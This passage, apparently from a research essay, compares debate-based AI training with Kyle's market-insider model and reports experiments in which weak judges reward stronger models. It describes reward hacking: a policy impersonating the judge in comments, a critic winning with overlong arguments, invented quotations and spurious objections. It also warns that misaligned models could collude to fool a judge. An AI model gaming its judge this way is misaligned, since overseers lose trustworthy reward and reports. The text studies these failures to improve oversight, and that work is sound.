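Drawing new tasks from the same pool doesn't solve the problem, because the company gradually learns what the pool is like. The evaluator has to find out what its test is missing, for instance from users' complaints, and shift the test towards those gaps. If it shifts a fraction ρ of the test each round, the fraction in the formula levels off at k/(ρN + k). With ρ at 0.1, this is 17% for 8 tasks per round and 44% for 32, and only the lower figure preserves some guarantee. Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language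 models. The loss was greatest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them. They say many real benchmarks operate this way.

Random testing is less useful in reinforcement learning. The company in the model works on untested skills because it believes they might come up, but training adjusts a policy only according to the rewards it receives. If an evaluator checks a random 5 of its 50 criteria on each answer, the average reward is the same as if it checked all 50, and the policy still gains nothing from doing well on a 51st. Information also leaks much faster, since a training run that scores 256 answers per step reveals more scores in two steps than a test with 8 tasks reveals in 60 rounds. Both settings still require updating the test towards its blind spots.

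### Adding a critic

Debate gives the evaluator more to read without changing its weights. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

The policy wrote a solution as "Alice", then criticized it as "Bob". The judge read the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If Alice won six of the eight votes, Alice's turn earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob's earned 0.25. Both rewards trained the same weights. The debate exists only to improve the training signal, so after training the developer uses only Alice's solutions.

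| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. That percentage is rough, because the whole gap is under five points and training with the answer key was run only once. The steadiness of debate's accuracy after its peak is more valuable, because on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

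Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice still took shortcuts but did not develop these tricks, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This made hacking faster, with or without a critic. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique brought the weakened judge's accuracy nearly back to that of the normal judge with one critique, but the reply made no difference with the normal judge.

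Bob also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the results were no better than with the judge alone. This fits a conjecture by Kenton and colleagues, in a blog post about the work, that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

### Competing insiders

Market theory offers a reason why a second informed party should help. Kyle's one-period calculation extends to N insiders who all know the share's value and trade independently. Each of them expects the others to push the price towards the share's value, which gives

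λ = [√N/(N + 1)] · √(Σ0/σu²)

combined average profit = [√N/(N + 1)] · √(Σ0σu²)

share of the insiders' information that reaches the price = N/(N + 1).

In the earlier example, the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares:

| Insiders | Combined average profit | Information that reaches the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 50% |
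| 2 | $4,714 | 67% |
| 10 | $2,875 | 91% |

A lone insider limits trading to avoid moving the price. With two insiders, each has less reason to do so, because the other will move the price anyway. Adding the second insider hardly reduces total insider profit but makes the price considerably more accurate.

Two insiders who cooperated could trade as one and earn the full $5,000. Kenton and colleagues warn of a similar problem with debate, which gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They recommend starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned, because models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

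The second party also needs information that isn't yet in the price. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge saw either the proposer's argument alone or that argument plus an assessment from a critic, played by the same model as the proposer. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

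| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the top three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had the critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what it says.

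### A critic that profits from error

Unlike a second insider, Bob can gain by misleading the judge. Kyle's insiders can profit only from prices that are wrong, because a share eventually pays what it is worth. If they push a price below the share's true value, they lose money. Bob's reward is higher whenever the judge votes against Alice, even if she is right. No reward in the debate depends on V, so a false objection that convinces the judge earns Bob as much as a true one. Rewards are also independent of V in "market making", a protocol Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020. One model forecasts the judge's eventual opinion, another looks for arguments that would change the forecast, and the payoff depends on what the judge ends up believing.

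In early runs without a word limit, the critic, Bob, learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. His critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits prevented the collapse. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it somehow. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

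Instructions to be honest made little difference. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put its accusations in bold and capital letters.

A developer with an answer key could instead reward Bob for being correct, which would restore the payment that a share provides. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen Alice as the judge. Bob learned to judge solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for judging them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could evidently recognize wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge, so in Kyle's terms, accurate information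 had little price impact.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a less encouraging result. Debate training made the policy's solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. Both used mathematics, where a judge can often check an objection by redoing the calculation. A judge of essays or research plans would have more trouble telling a sound objection from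 a merely persuasive one.
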